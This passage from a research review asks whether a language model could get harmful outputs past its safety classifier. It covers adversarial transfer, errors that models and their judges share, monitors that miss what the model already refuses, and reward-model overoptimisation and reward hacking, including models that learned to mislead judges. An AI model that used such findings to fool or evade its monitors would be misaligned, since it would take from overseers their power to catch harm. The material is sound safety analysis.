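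The difference between the two kinds of target matters when choosing a safety classifier. A probe on the governed model resembles an image classifier that adds one new layer to a fixed base. Attacks developed on other classifiers with the same base transferred best to targets of this kind. A separate safety classifier, made by retraining all the weights of a related model, is closer to the fully retrained targets. Those were much harder to fool with attacks developed on other classifiers with the same base, though apparently not with attacks developed on the base itself.

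### Detectors with a single score and a threshold

Most image classifiers assign each image to one of many classes. A deepfake detector works more like a safety classifier, because it gives each image a single score and flags the image if the score passes a threshold. The attacker wants a picture made or altered by AI to pass as authentic. For *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors, one for every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (on general photographs or on face recognition) and five sets of training deepfakes.

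Mamede and colleagues altered 2,000 deepfakes against each detector with two attacks, changing each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The first attack, AutoAttack, combines several standard methods. The second, CW-EOT, searches for a change that still works after small random rotations, shifts and noise. The altered pictures almost always fooled the detector they were made for. They then counted how often these pictures fooled each of the other detectors, leaving out deepfakes that the detector being tested had missed before the attack.

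To separate the causes, they compared pairs of detectors that shared a property with pairs that did not share it but were alike in other relevant ways. The table gives the increase in the success rate in percentage points.

| Shared by source and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training deepfakes | 3.19 | 19.03 |
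| Broad type of architecture only | 3.73 | 7.12 |

Every kind of similarity between models helped the attacker, but the most helpful kind varied by attack. A developer therefore can't rule out transfer by removing one similarity, such as by giving the safety classifier a different architecture. Most of the pairs with the same pretraining had different architectures, so they could not have started from the same weights, but learning from the same general data was enough to make them more alike. The same could be true of two language models of different sizes from one developer.

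Most attempts still failed. AutoAttack fooled the target 7.21% of the time and CW-EOT 19.52%, averaged over all source models. When the source and target had matching pretraining, CW-EOT succeeded 27–33% of the time. If a failed attempt had triggered a shutdown, the attacker would usually have been stopped on its first try.

Mamede and colleagues also report a much higher figure, 64.48%, for sources that had neither the target's architecture nor its full set of training deepfakes. This is the share of deepfakes with at least one altered version that fooled the target, out of 60 or 80 versions each, depending on the target. It is an upper bound for an attacker without feedback, who would not know which version to submit. Still, it means that a detector's resistance to one source is weak evidence of its resistance to others. The researchers trained each detector only once, so some differences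 between detectors may be due to chance.

### Classifiers trained to resist attacks

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which a developer trains a classifier on images altered to fool it. In symbols, the training looks for weights that minimise the average of

max L(x + δ, y) over all changes δ with no pixel altered by more than ε

where L measures the error on image x with correct answer y. The classifier has to do well on the worst permitted change to each image, so it relies less on fragile features. If fragile features were the only cause of transfer, changes should transfer poorly between classifiers trained this way.

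Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found the opposite. They applied adversarial training to 36 architectures, then tested how well attacks transferred from eight source models to 16 target models. Half of the sources and half of the targets had standard training, and the rest had adversarial training. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on the changed images, so lower accuracy means more transfer.

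| Training of the source | Adversarially trained targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Standard | 48.09% | 32.88% |

The adversarially trained targets were the hardest to fool with image changes made using standard models, but the easiest to fool with changes made using other adversarially trained models. To find out why, Awad and colleagues looked at which pixels most influenced the models' answers. In a picture of an ostrich, an adversarially trained model relied on the head, body and legs, while a standard one relied on feather texture and patches of background. Different adversarially trained models probably learn to recognise the same visible parts, so a change that disrupts those parts fools all of them.

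But this test allowed large changes, up to 16 brightness steps, while the classifiers had trained on changes of up to 2. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, warn that changes this large can damage what the picture shows and so confuse many classifiers, even ones that share no weakness. When they lowered the limit from 16 steps to 4 and reran the same seven attacks, the best average transfer between standard classifiers dropped from 71.9% to 14.3%.

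Between adversarially trained classifiers, a simple four-step attack transferred only 5.8% of the time on average. But these classifiers are hard to fool even with full access, and direct attacks succeeded only 14–42% of the time. Transfer therefore worked roughly a fifth as often as direct attack. Between standard classifiers, the same attack fooled its source every time but transferred only 2.8% of the time. Wang and colleagues thus confirm that adversarially trained classifiers share weaknesses, but the absolute risk in their test is much smaller than one would expect from Awad and colleagues' numbers.

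Their results also show that two classifiers can share an architecture or a base model and still rarely be fooled by the same changes. In one test, a standard classifier and an adversarially trained one had the same architecture. Changes computed on the standard classifier fooled the other in 0.4% of cases, and changes computed on the adversarially trained one fooled the standard one in 5.6%. Another test used CLIP, an image model that supplies a language model with information about pictures, and three versions of it hardened by further adversarial training. Changes computed on the original CLIP fooled the hardened versions in at most 0.6% of cases. Changes computed on one hardened version fooled another in 6.0–11.8% of cases, which for some pairs was close to the 12.8–13.8% success rate of direct attacks. Adversarial training apparently removed most of the weaknesses the three versions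 inherited from CLIP and gave them new ones in common.

How far this applies to safety classifiers is uncertain. Wang and colleagues excluded classifiers that detect and reject attacks because they do not expect such classifiers to share weaknesses in the same way. If the pattern holds, a developer could reduce the weaknesses that a governed model and its classifier share by hardening only the classifier, whereas hardening both on the same attacks might increase them.

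### Predicting a single attempt

All these success rates are averages over many images. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, argue that such averages exaggerate the danger, because many real attackers need to know whether one particular attempt will work. In their example, a person trying to get past an airport's face recognition needs better than an 80% chance of success, because failing means getting caught. A governed model that would be stopped by a single flag would be in a similar position.

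Katzir and Elovici tested an attacker who knows everything about the target except its weights. They trained 101 networks on the same small pictures with the same architecture and method, so that only the random starting weights differed. They then altered pictures to fool one network and tested them on the other 100. On average, an altered picture fooled 36% of those targets, and only 8% in a similar experiment with handwritten digits. Different changes to the same picture often fooled different targets.

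Katzir and Elovici then added a second source, also identical except for its starting weights, and used it to compute a matching set of changed pictures with the same settings. The pictures from the two sources had the same result on a given target in 80% of cases, but mostly because neither picture fooled it. When Katzir and Elovici left out the pictures that fooled no target, agreement fell to 27%, or to 14% if the target also had to produce the same wrong answer as the source. An attacker therefore could not rely on even a near-copy of the target to predict whether a picture would fool it.

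Knowing less about the target's type made prediction even harder. In another test, the source was a neural network and the targets were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The changed digits fooled these targets 74% of the time, far more often than they fooled other neural networks. But a picture's success against neural networks was only weakly correlated with its success against random forests (0.24).

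The experiments make transfer look less predictable than it needs to be, because the attack method leaves each changed picture very close to the source's decision boundary, where a slightly different boundary in the target is enough to undo the effect. Pushing pictures further past the boundary makes transfer more reliable, as Szegedy and colleagues found when they enlarged their changes. An attacker could also train many near-copies and keep only the pictures that fool most of them. A picture that fools 80 of 100 near-copies should fool another near-copy about 80% of the time, but very few pictures in the digits experiment transferred that well.

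Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, had more success predicting average transfer rates. They measured how similarly pairs of networks respond to the same images, and for some attacks they could predict the average rate with more than 90% accuracy, though the results varied across subsets of the data. An average rate may help a developer compare possible safety classifiers, but an attacker can't use it to tell which attempt will work.

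If the first flag shuts the model down and each attempt passes with probability p, independently of the others, the expected number of passes before shutdown is p/(1 − p). At the 19.52% average that Mamede and colleagues found for CW-EOT, this is 0.24, so a typical attacker gets nothing through. At the 36% average that Katzir and Elovici found for near-identical networks, it is 0.56. At 80% it is 4. Transfer is therefore useful against such a strict trigger only at rates well above the averages in these experiments, unless a single harmful output is enough, in which case even a 20% chance would worry the operator.

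### From changed pixels to written text

In most of these experiments, the attacker computes the changes from the source's gradients. The attacker in the study by Awad and colleagues, for example, has the source's architecture, weights and gradients, and sends the target no queries during the search. A language model has no such access while writing text, even to itself. It normally cannot read its own weights as numbers, and generating text involves no gradient computation. Even if the governed model is related to the classifier, it would still need a copy of a related model to experiment on, along with enough computing power and time to run the search before anyone noticed.

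Changing text is also more likely to alter its meaning than changing an image is. The base-only attack of Arakelyan and colleagues pushes an image's representation as far as possible from the original. Text whose representation has changed that much may mean something else, in which case the classifier would be right not to flag it.

In most of these studies, the source and target also do the same job, whereas a governed model writes text and a safety classifier scores it. Papernot and colleagues expected transfer between models trained for the same task. The base-only attack suggests that transfer does not strictly require a shared task, but the attack still relies on gradients.

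Without access to the classifier's gradients, the model would have to rely on its own judgement of which outputs look harmless. This would help it evade the classifier only if the model and the classifier make the same mistakes on ordinary text. Experiments with altered pixels cannot establish whether they do.

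## Language models that share mistakes with their judges

Many safety classifiers are language models that may have learned from much of the same text as the models they monitor. A classifier and the model it monitors could therefore misjudge the same outputs, even when nobody is trying to fool either. How many harmful outputs get through depends on how often each is wrong and how often they make the same mistakes.

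### The cost of correlated misses

Suppose an operator runs two classifiers on every output and stops the model if either raises a flag. A harmful output gets through only if both miss it. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of harmful outputs that the two classifiers miss. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated. If the two miss rates are equal, ρ is 1 when both classifiers miss exactly the same outputs. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two models that check the same claims, and it applies equally to misses:

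P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

The table shows the result for two classifiers that each miss 5%.

| Correlation ρ | Both miss | Chance that the second misses an output the first has missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 0.25 | 1.4% | 28.8% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

An operator who assumes that two classifiers make independent errors expects the second to catch 19 of every 20 harmful outputs that the first misses. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second catches fewer than half of them, and about ten times as many harmful outputs get past both classifiers as the operator expects.

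The same calculation applies when a single classifier guards a model trained to refuse harmful requests. The model's refusals are the first safeguard and the classifier is the second, and the combination is weaker if both fail on the same requests.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers met this problem decades ago. Some proposed having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions at once and accepting the majority's answer. This greatly improves reliability if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

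Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests.

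Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But there were 1,255 tests on which at least two programs failed, compared with the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Some of the students had made the same mistakes. More than one program checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing only for an angle of zero, when the angle could also be 180 degrees. Four programs compared the cosines of angles rather than the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. A shared education does not obviously explain these mistakes, because all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had found by then involved programs from both universities.

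Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. Another possibility is that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. Something similar could happen with safety classifiers if developers use other language models to look for misses, because those models might overlook the same cases. Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small application and might not extend to others. Supporters of the multi-version method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

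### Wrong answers on exams

Language models have more in common than those students did, since developers train them on overlapping data with similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice exams. They used published answers from two leaderboards. The one run by the company Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford University's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

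They also used a regression to estimate how this agreement varies with what two models have in common. The last three rows of the table give the estimated increase in agreement, in percentage points, with the other recorded properties held constant.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, average over pairs | 42.3% | 60% |
| Expected if models chose among the wrong answers at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
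| Increase if both models come from the same company | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Increase if both have the same base architecture | 7.6 | no data |
| Increase if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 | 13.6 |

Models share more mistakes when they have the same developer or architecture, but models from different companies already share most of them. On HELM, the accuracy of the two models mattered far more to how often they made the same mistakes than whether they came from the same company. One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. An operator who buys a safety classifier from another company can't assume that its mistakes will differ from those of the model it monitors.

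The comparison with random choice makes the overlap look larger than it is. Exam writers include wrong answers that attract people who half know the subject, so even unrelated models would often pick the same one. The agreement rate also doesn't translate directly to safety classifiers. A classifier either flags an output or doesn't, so two classifiers that miss the same output always give the same wrong answer. The useful measure for classifiers is how often both are wrong about the same output, and Kim and colleagues' agreement rate doesn't show this because it includes only questions that both models got wrong.

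*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports still more overlap. Models that answered one of its legal questions wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. A shutdown trigger that fires when any one classifier raises a flag would prevent a lone correct classifier from being outvoted, but it would also act on every classifier's false alarms.

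### A measure of similarity

Two very accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their mistakes were unrelated. Two models that each answer 70% of a set of four-option questions correctly would then both be right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the questions. Both would be wrong on 9%, and on a third of those they would choose the same wrong option by chance, which adds 3%. Chance agreement is therefore 52%. If the two models actually agree on 76%, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. A similarity of 0 means they agree no more than unrelated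 models would, and 1 means they always agree.

Goel and colleagues compute the observed agreement from the probabilities each model assigns to the options, so two models that give the same answer with very different confidence count as less similar. If there are only two possible answers and the models are equally accurate, the version of their similarity measure that doesn't use probabilities equals the correlation ρ in the formula for two classifiers.

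They applied the measure to 130 models, divided into five groups by accuracy, and calculated each model's average similarity to the models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy, which supports Kim and colleagues' finding with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so question difficulty explains little of the rise. If the trend continues, better safety classifiers will miss less but share more of their remaining misses with other capable models.

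### Judges that approve of their own mistakes

Developers often use one language model, called a judge, to grade another's answers. Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each of several companies and used its answers to grade the other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

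Goel and colleagues tested this with judges that graded written answers. They gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions and had nine judges decide, without seeing the solutions, whether each answer was correct. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model correct on 71% of the questions and a larger Llama model correct on 67%. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

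Accuracy could explain why models similar to a judge get higher grades, because the judges are accurate too and more accurate models could resemble them more. Goel and colleagues therefore controlled for each model's accuracy when they calculated the correlation between grade and similarity. The correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 for the nine judges, so each judge tended to give higher grades to models more like itself. This does not show that similarity causes the higher grades. Testing that would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

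Having more judges helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges and calculated how many independent judges the panel is worth. For k judges with average correlation ρ, the usual formula is

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

With nine judges, this gives about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or about 50 cases. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one.

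### Judgements of harm

Most of these results concern exam questions and the grading of answers. A safety classifier has to recognise harm, and two models that make the same factual mistake won't necessarily miss the same harmful output. Several studies from 2026 examine tasks closer to a safety classifier's.

Two papers reached different conclusions about whether judges are more lenient towards harmful replies from their own model family. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how safely language models deal with children, found that judges were modestly less likely to call replies from their own family unacceptable, after allowing for differences in how strict the judges were and how often each model's replies were bad. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of mental health counselling by language models, found no sign of such favouritism. But its evidence is weak because it compared only how often an OpenAI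 judge and a Google judge agreed (on 60.3% of replies from an OpenAI model and 61.9% of those from a Google model), which doesn't show whether either judge was lenient. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models tend to rate text as less harmful when it is presented as their own.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested how well language models recognise dangerous actions by AI agents, which are models that use software tools, for example to change a database. Two Anthropic models each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions they should have blocked. If their misses had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both models, but 5.2% did. With these numbers, the two-classifier formula gives a correlation of about 0.43, close to the 0.5 in the example.

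Yang also paired one of these models with a simple program that looks for 174 patterns in the text of an action. Alone, the program missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, more than either model. Together, the program and the model missed only 1.3%, about the rate expected if their mistakes were independent. A cruder safeguard that works differently was therefore a more useful second check than another good language model. But the program needs suitable patterns, and it missed 52.9% on a set of actions from an area its patterns did not cover. Also, nobody in the study was trying to get past the safeguards, and an attacker who knew the patterns could avoid them.

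Part of the overlap may arise because some cases are hard for all models, as Knight and Leveson had suspected for programs. Yang estimated that difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on the measure used. Choosing models from different companies gave no clear advantage.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) comes closest to studying the relation between a governed model and its classifier. Karne gave 647 harmful requests to a Google model and to seven classifiers, four that read the text and three that read the model's activations. Each classifier had a threshold at which it flagged 1% of ordinary requests. Every classifier caught a larger share of the requests that the model refused than of those it answered. In the part of the test where the model answered most often, the share caught was 1.1 to 6.4 times as large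 for refused requests as for answered ones. A classifier's overall detection rate overstates its value, because many of its correct flags are on requests the model would have refused anyway.

When Karne let the text classifiers flag 10% of ordinary requests, the gap narrowed, but they still caught refused requests 1.7 times as often on average. The three classifiers that used the model's activations had ratios of 2.8 to 3.2, higher than those of three of the four text classifiers. Combining classifiers helped little, since 15 of the 21 possible pairs missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Flagging every request that either member of a pair flagged never outperformed the best single classifier at the same rate of false alarms.

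None of the four text classifiers came from the model's developer, so shared misses of this kind don't require a shared developer. Retraining can reduce them. One classifier caught 89% of the requests that the model answered, up from 24%, after Karne retrained it on examples of what it had missed and matching harmless ones. All seven classifiers scored only requests, so a classifier that scored the model's replies might still have detected the harm.

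### Whether a different lineage helps

These results give a developer little reason to expect much from changing only the classifier's lineage. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models of very different sizes from five families. They trained simple probes to tell true claims from false ones and counted how often the probes on two models both accepted a false claim. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) also found no measurable gain in detection from combining equally capable monitor models of different lineages.

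According to the formula, a lower correlation made little difference because correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors that Gorbett and colleagues measured. Their probes were wrong fairly often, so some errors coincided by chance. A lower correlation could matter more for good classifiers. If two classifiers each miss only 5%, few misses coincide by chance, and at a correlation of 0.36 nearly nine tenths of the joint misses come from the correlation. Reducing it to 0.26 would then cut the joint miss rate by about a quarter, from 2.0% to 1.5%. The developer would get this reduction only if the unrelated classifier were as accurate as the related one.

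In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, the errors of probes that read activations were slightly more correlated than those of models that answered in text, at 0.28 compared with 0.25. Both probes in a pair accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for pairs of text-answering models, but only because the probes were more accurate. Cunningham and colleagues found lower agreement between a probe and a separate classifier, which does not contradict this result because Gorbett and colleagues compared probes with other probes.

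### Sharing a mistake and predicting one

When a governed model and its classifier tend to make the same mistakes, the classifier is more likely to miss accidental harm and less likely to miss deliberate harm, provided the model doesn't choose its outputs with the classifier in mind. Suppose each fails to recognise 5% of harmful outputs, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. If the model produces a harmful output that it takes to be harmless, such as code with a dangerous flaw it has overlooked, the classifier misses it 52.5% of the time. If the model recognises the output as harmful and produces it anyway, the classifier misses it only 2.5% of the time.

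To deliberately choose outputs that the classifier would miss, a model would have to recognise an output as harmful and predict that the classifier would not. Shared lineage might help with the prediction, because related models may respond to similar features of a text. But the studies of correlated errors measure only whether two models are wrong about the same things, not whether one can predict the other's errors in cases it gets right itself. If training instead selected for outputs that the classifier misses, the model would not need to make this prediction.

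## Reward models: training against a judge without its gradients

Developers train most chatbots partly on scores from a learned judge, and the chatbots tend to pick up habits that exploit the judge's mistakes. The chatbot does not have to intend this. The training uses only the judge's scores, not its weights or gradients. Researchers have measured the problem in detail because it makes chatbots worse.

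### How scores change a model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, usually a language model adapted to give each reply a single score. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the chatbot then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely.

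One widely used algorithm, GRPO, compares several replies to the same prompt. A reply with score rᵢ gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where m is the mean of the group's scores and s their standard deviation. If four replies score 2, 4, 4 and 6, their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The algorithm makes the last reply more likely and the first less likely. For this it needs the gradient of the chatbot's own probabilities, which the developer can compute because the developer has the chatbot's weights. From the judge it needs only the four scores.

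Training is thus a kind of search by queries, but the algorithm runs the search and the chatbot never receives a score. A low score doesn't end the search, so one training run can query the judge hundreds of thousands of times.

### A large model in place of the truth

Measuring how far a chatbot exploits its judge requires a second, more reliable judgement of a huge number of replies, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they defined as correct. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of replies. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised the replies of a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against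 one proxy at a time and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

They optimised the proxy score in two ways. Best-of-n sampling has the language model write n replies and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model's weights. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, as in RLHF.

One of their test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 replies, according to a small proxy, was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Single questions are erratic, and the best of 30,000 replies to this one beat the sponge on both scores. Averaged over many questions, however, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two simple curves fit the average gold score R:

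best-of-n: R(d) = d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d·(α − β·log d)

Here d measures how far the replies have moved from those of the starting model, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The second curve can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the first curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well.

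### Distance from the starting model

The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of log(P(y) / P₀(y)) over the replies y of the optimised system

P₀(y) is the probability that the starting model writes y, P(y) is the probability that the optimised system produces it, and log is the natural logarithm.

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence depends only on n. Let u be the share of the starting model's replies that a given reply beats on the proxy score. The reply wins only if the other n − 1 replies all score lower, so choosing the best makes it n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. Over the winning replies, log u averages −1/n, which gives

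KL = log n + (n − 1)·(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8. For n = 1,000, it is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9. The table also shows the gold score for a made-up proxy with α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Replies to choose from (n) | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
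| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. For this proxy, the replies would be no better than the starting model's at d = 4, which takes about 24 million replies per question. Best-of-n sampling therefore rarely does much damage. Reinforcement learning can go much further because each training step builds on the last. Its curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. However, the two methods are hard to compare by KL, because it took more KL with reinforcement learning both to improve the replies and to make them worse.

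### Why quality falls, and what delays it

Random errors in the judge would not make quality fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality X plus unrelated noise Z, and both follow normal distributions with mean zero. A reply with proxy score c then has an expected quality of

c · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the two variances are equal, quality rises half as fast as the score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to replies unlike any in the judge's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the judge may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping. Optimising against a safety classifier would likewise move a model's outputs away from those used to test the classifier.

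With a larger proxy, the gold score starts to fall later. In the reinforcement learning experiments, α was about the same for proxies of all sizes, while β shrank as they grew. In the made-up best-of-n example, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.2 would move the gold score's peak from 150 replies to about 1,400 and raise it from 1 to 1.25. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the optimised model mattered little, and the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for a model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion.

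Developers often penalize a model during training for moving away from its starting version. In these experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. Retraining the judge during the run looks more promising. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining it on fresh comparisons k times, at equal distances, would raise the final gold score by β·d·log k if α and β stay the same.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much the judge's training data limits the possible improvement. If the judge learned from M comparisons and K is the largest permitted KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

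√min(log M, K)

This is because M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies, and the best of many random draws improves only slowly with their number. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation can only exploit the judge. Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The square root of log M explained about 95–99% of the variation in the peak gold score, although log M itself fitted almost as well. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range they tested, raises √log M by only 40%, so it takes a lot of extra data to make a judge safer to optimise against.

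### Stronger judges

Gao and colleagues used models that are tiny by current standards, and they assumed that their gold model could stand in for people. They also warned that the curves may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating a judge. Newer experiments still find the same pattern. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, reports it for reinforcement learning, for training directly on preferences and for selecting among finished replies. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found that five high-quality reward models still had known biases, for example towards long, flattering or overconfident answers.

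Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the gold-model design with an open-weight OpenAI model of 120 billion parameters as the gold judge. They trained judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on its scores, then trained three language models against those judges. When the judge scored without reasoning first, the trained models eventually received nearly perfect scores from it but poor scores from the gold judge. Using larger judges delayed this but did not prevent it.

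Judges that reasoned before scoring did not solve the problem. The models trained against them got high scores from the gold judge, but Liu and colleagues read the replies and found that the models had learned to write text that misled the gold judge as well. One of these models also got high marks from GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. The high scores came after roughly 700 to 1,000 training steps, by which time the training judge had scored at least 700,000 replies.

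This is transfer without any gradients from a judge. It partly depended on the reasoning judges having learned from the gold judge's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained judges without that reasoning, the models trained against them still exploited those judges but no longer did well with the gold judge. The success with GPT-4.1 is harder to explain this way, and it did not extend to the models that started from the other two language models.

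Accuracy on a fixed test set did not predict which judges would stay reliable when a model was trained against them. One judge that did not reason agreed with the gold judge slightly more than one that did (89.7 compared with 89.3, where 100 is perfect agreement), but training against the non-reasoning judge gave much worse results according to the gold judge. A safety classifier's detection rate on a test set may be just as poor at predicting how reliable it would be if a model were trained against it.

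Exploitation can also appear suddenly. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a training run in which a model's accuracy on factual questions, as marked by GPT-4o, jumped from about 5% to about 95% around step 400. Only 6.7% of the responses marked correct contained the right answer. The model had found a formatting style that the judge favoured. The other models and reward settings in the same project showed nothing unusual, so testing only those would have given a developer no warning.

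In commercial models, even a slight bias in a reward can have visible effects. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing use of goblin metaphors to a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward gave higher average scores to replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The metaphors also spread to replies without the personality, and some of the affected text entered the training data for a later model. OpenAI removed the reward, but only after GPT-5.5 had started training. Users noticed the goblins because they were odd, but harmful outputs that a safety classifier misses might not draw attention in the same way.

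### How a safety classifier becomes part of training

A safety classifier puts this pressure on a model when its verdicts influence what the model learns or which model the developer keeps, but not when it only monitors a finished model. For example, the developer might subtract a penalty from the reward for each flag, discard flagged runs and train on the rest, or release whichever version of a model raises the fewest flags. A shutdown trigger that is active during training can have the same effect even if its verdicts aren't part of the reward, because a run that stops early can't finish its task and may earn no reward.

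A made-up example shows how discarding flagged runs changes what remains. Suppose a model produces 10 harmful outputs per million. Nine are of a kind the classifier catches 99% of the time, and one is of a kind it catches 55% of the time, so it catches about 95% overall. The developer discards what the classifier flags and trains the next model to imitate the rest, so the next model produces the two kinds in the proportions that survived. The last column assumes that something else in the training, such as a reward for finishing tasks quickly, brings the total back to 10 per million each time.

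| Rounds of discarding | Harmful outputs of the harder kind | Detection rate | Missed per million | Missed per million if total harm stays at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 95% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 83% | 62% | 0.20 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 99.6% | 55% | 0.09 | 4.5 |

Discarding flagged runs makes the model safer if nothing else in the training rewards harm, although the classifier still gets worse at detecting harmful outputs. If training still rewards harmful shortcuts, the classifier misses about eight times as many harmful outputs after two rounds as it did at the start. Experiments have shown that training a model against a monitor can remove the signs the monitor detects without removing the behaviour.

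A classifier may still exert less pressure than a reward model. A reward model always scores some outputs higher than others, whereas a simple penalty for flags disappears once outputs stay below the threshold. This difference would be lost if the penalty were based on the classifier's score instead of its flags, because even unflagged outputs could get more reward by scoring lower. Training can also reinforce only what the model produces, so if harmful outputs are very rare during training, there will be few harmful outputs that the classifier missed to reinforce.

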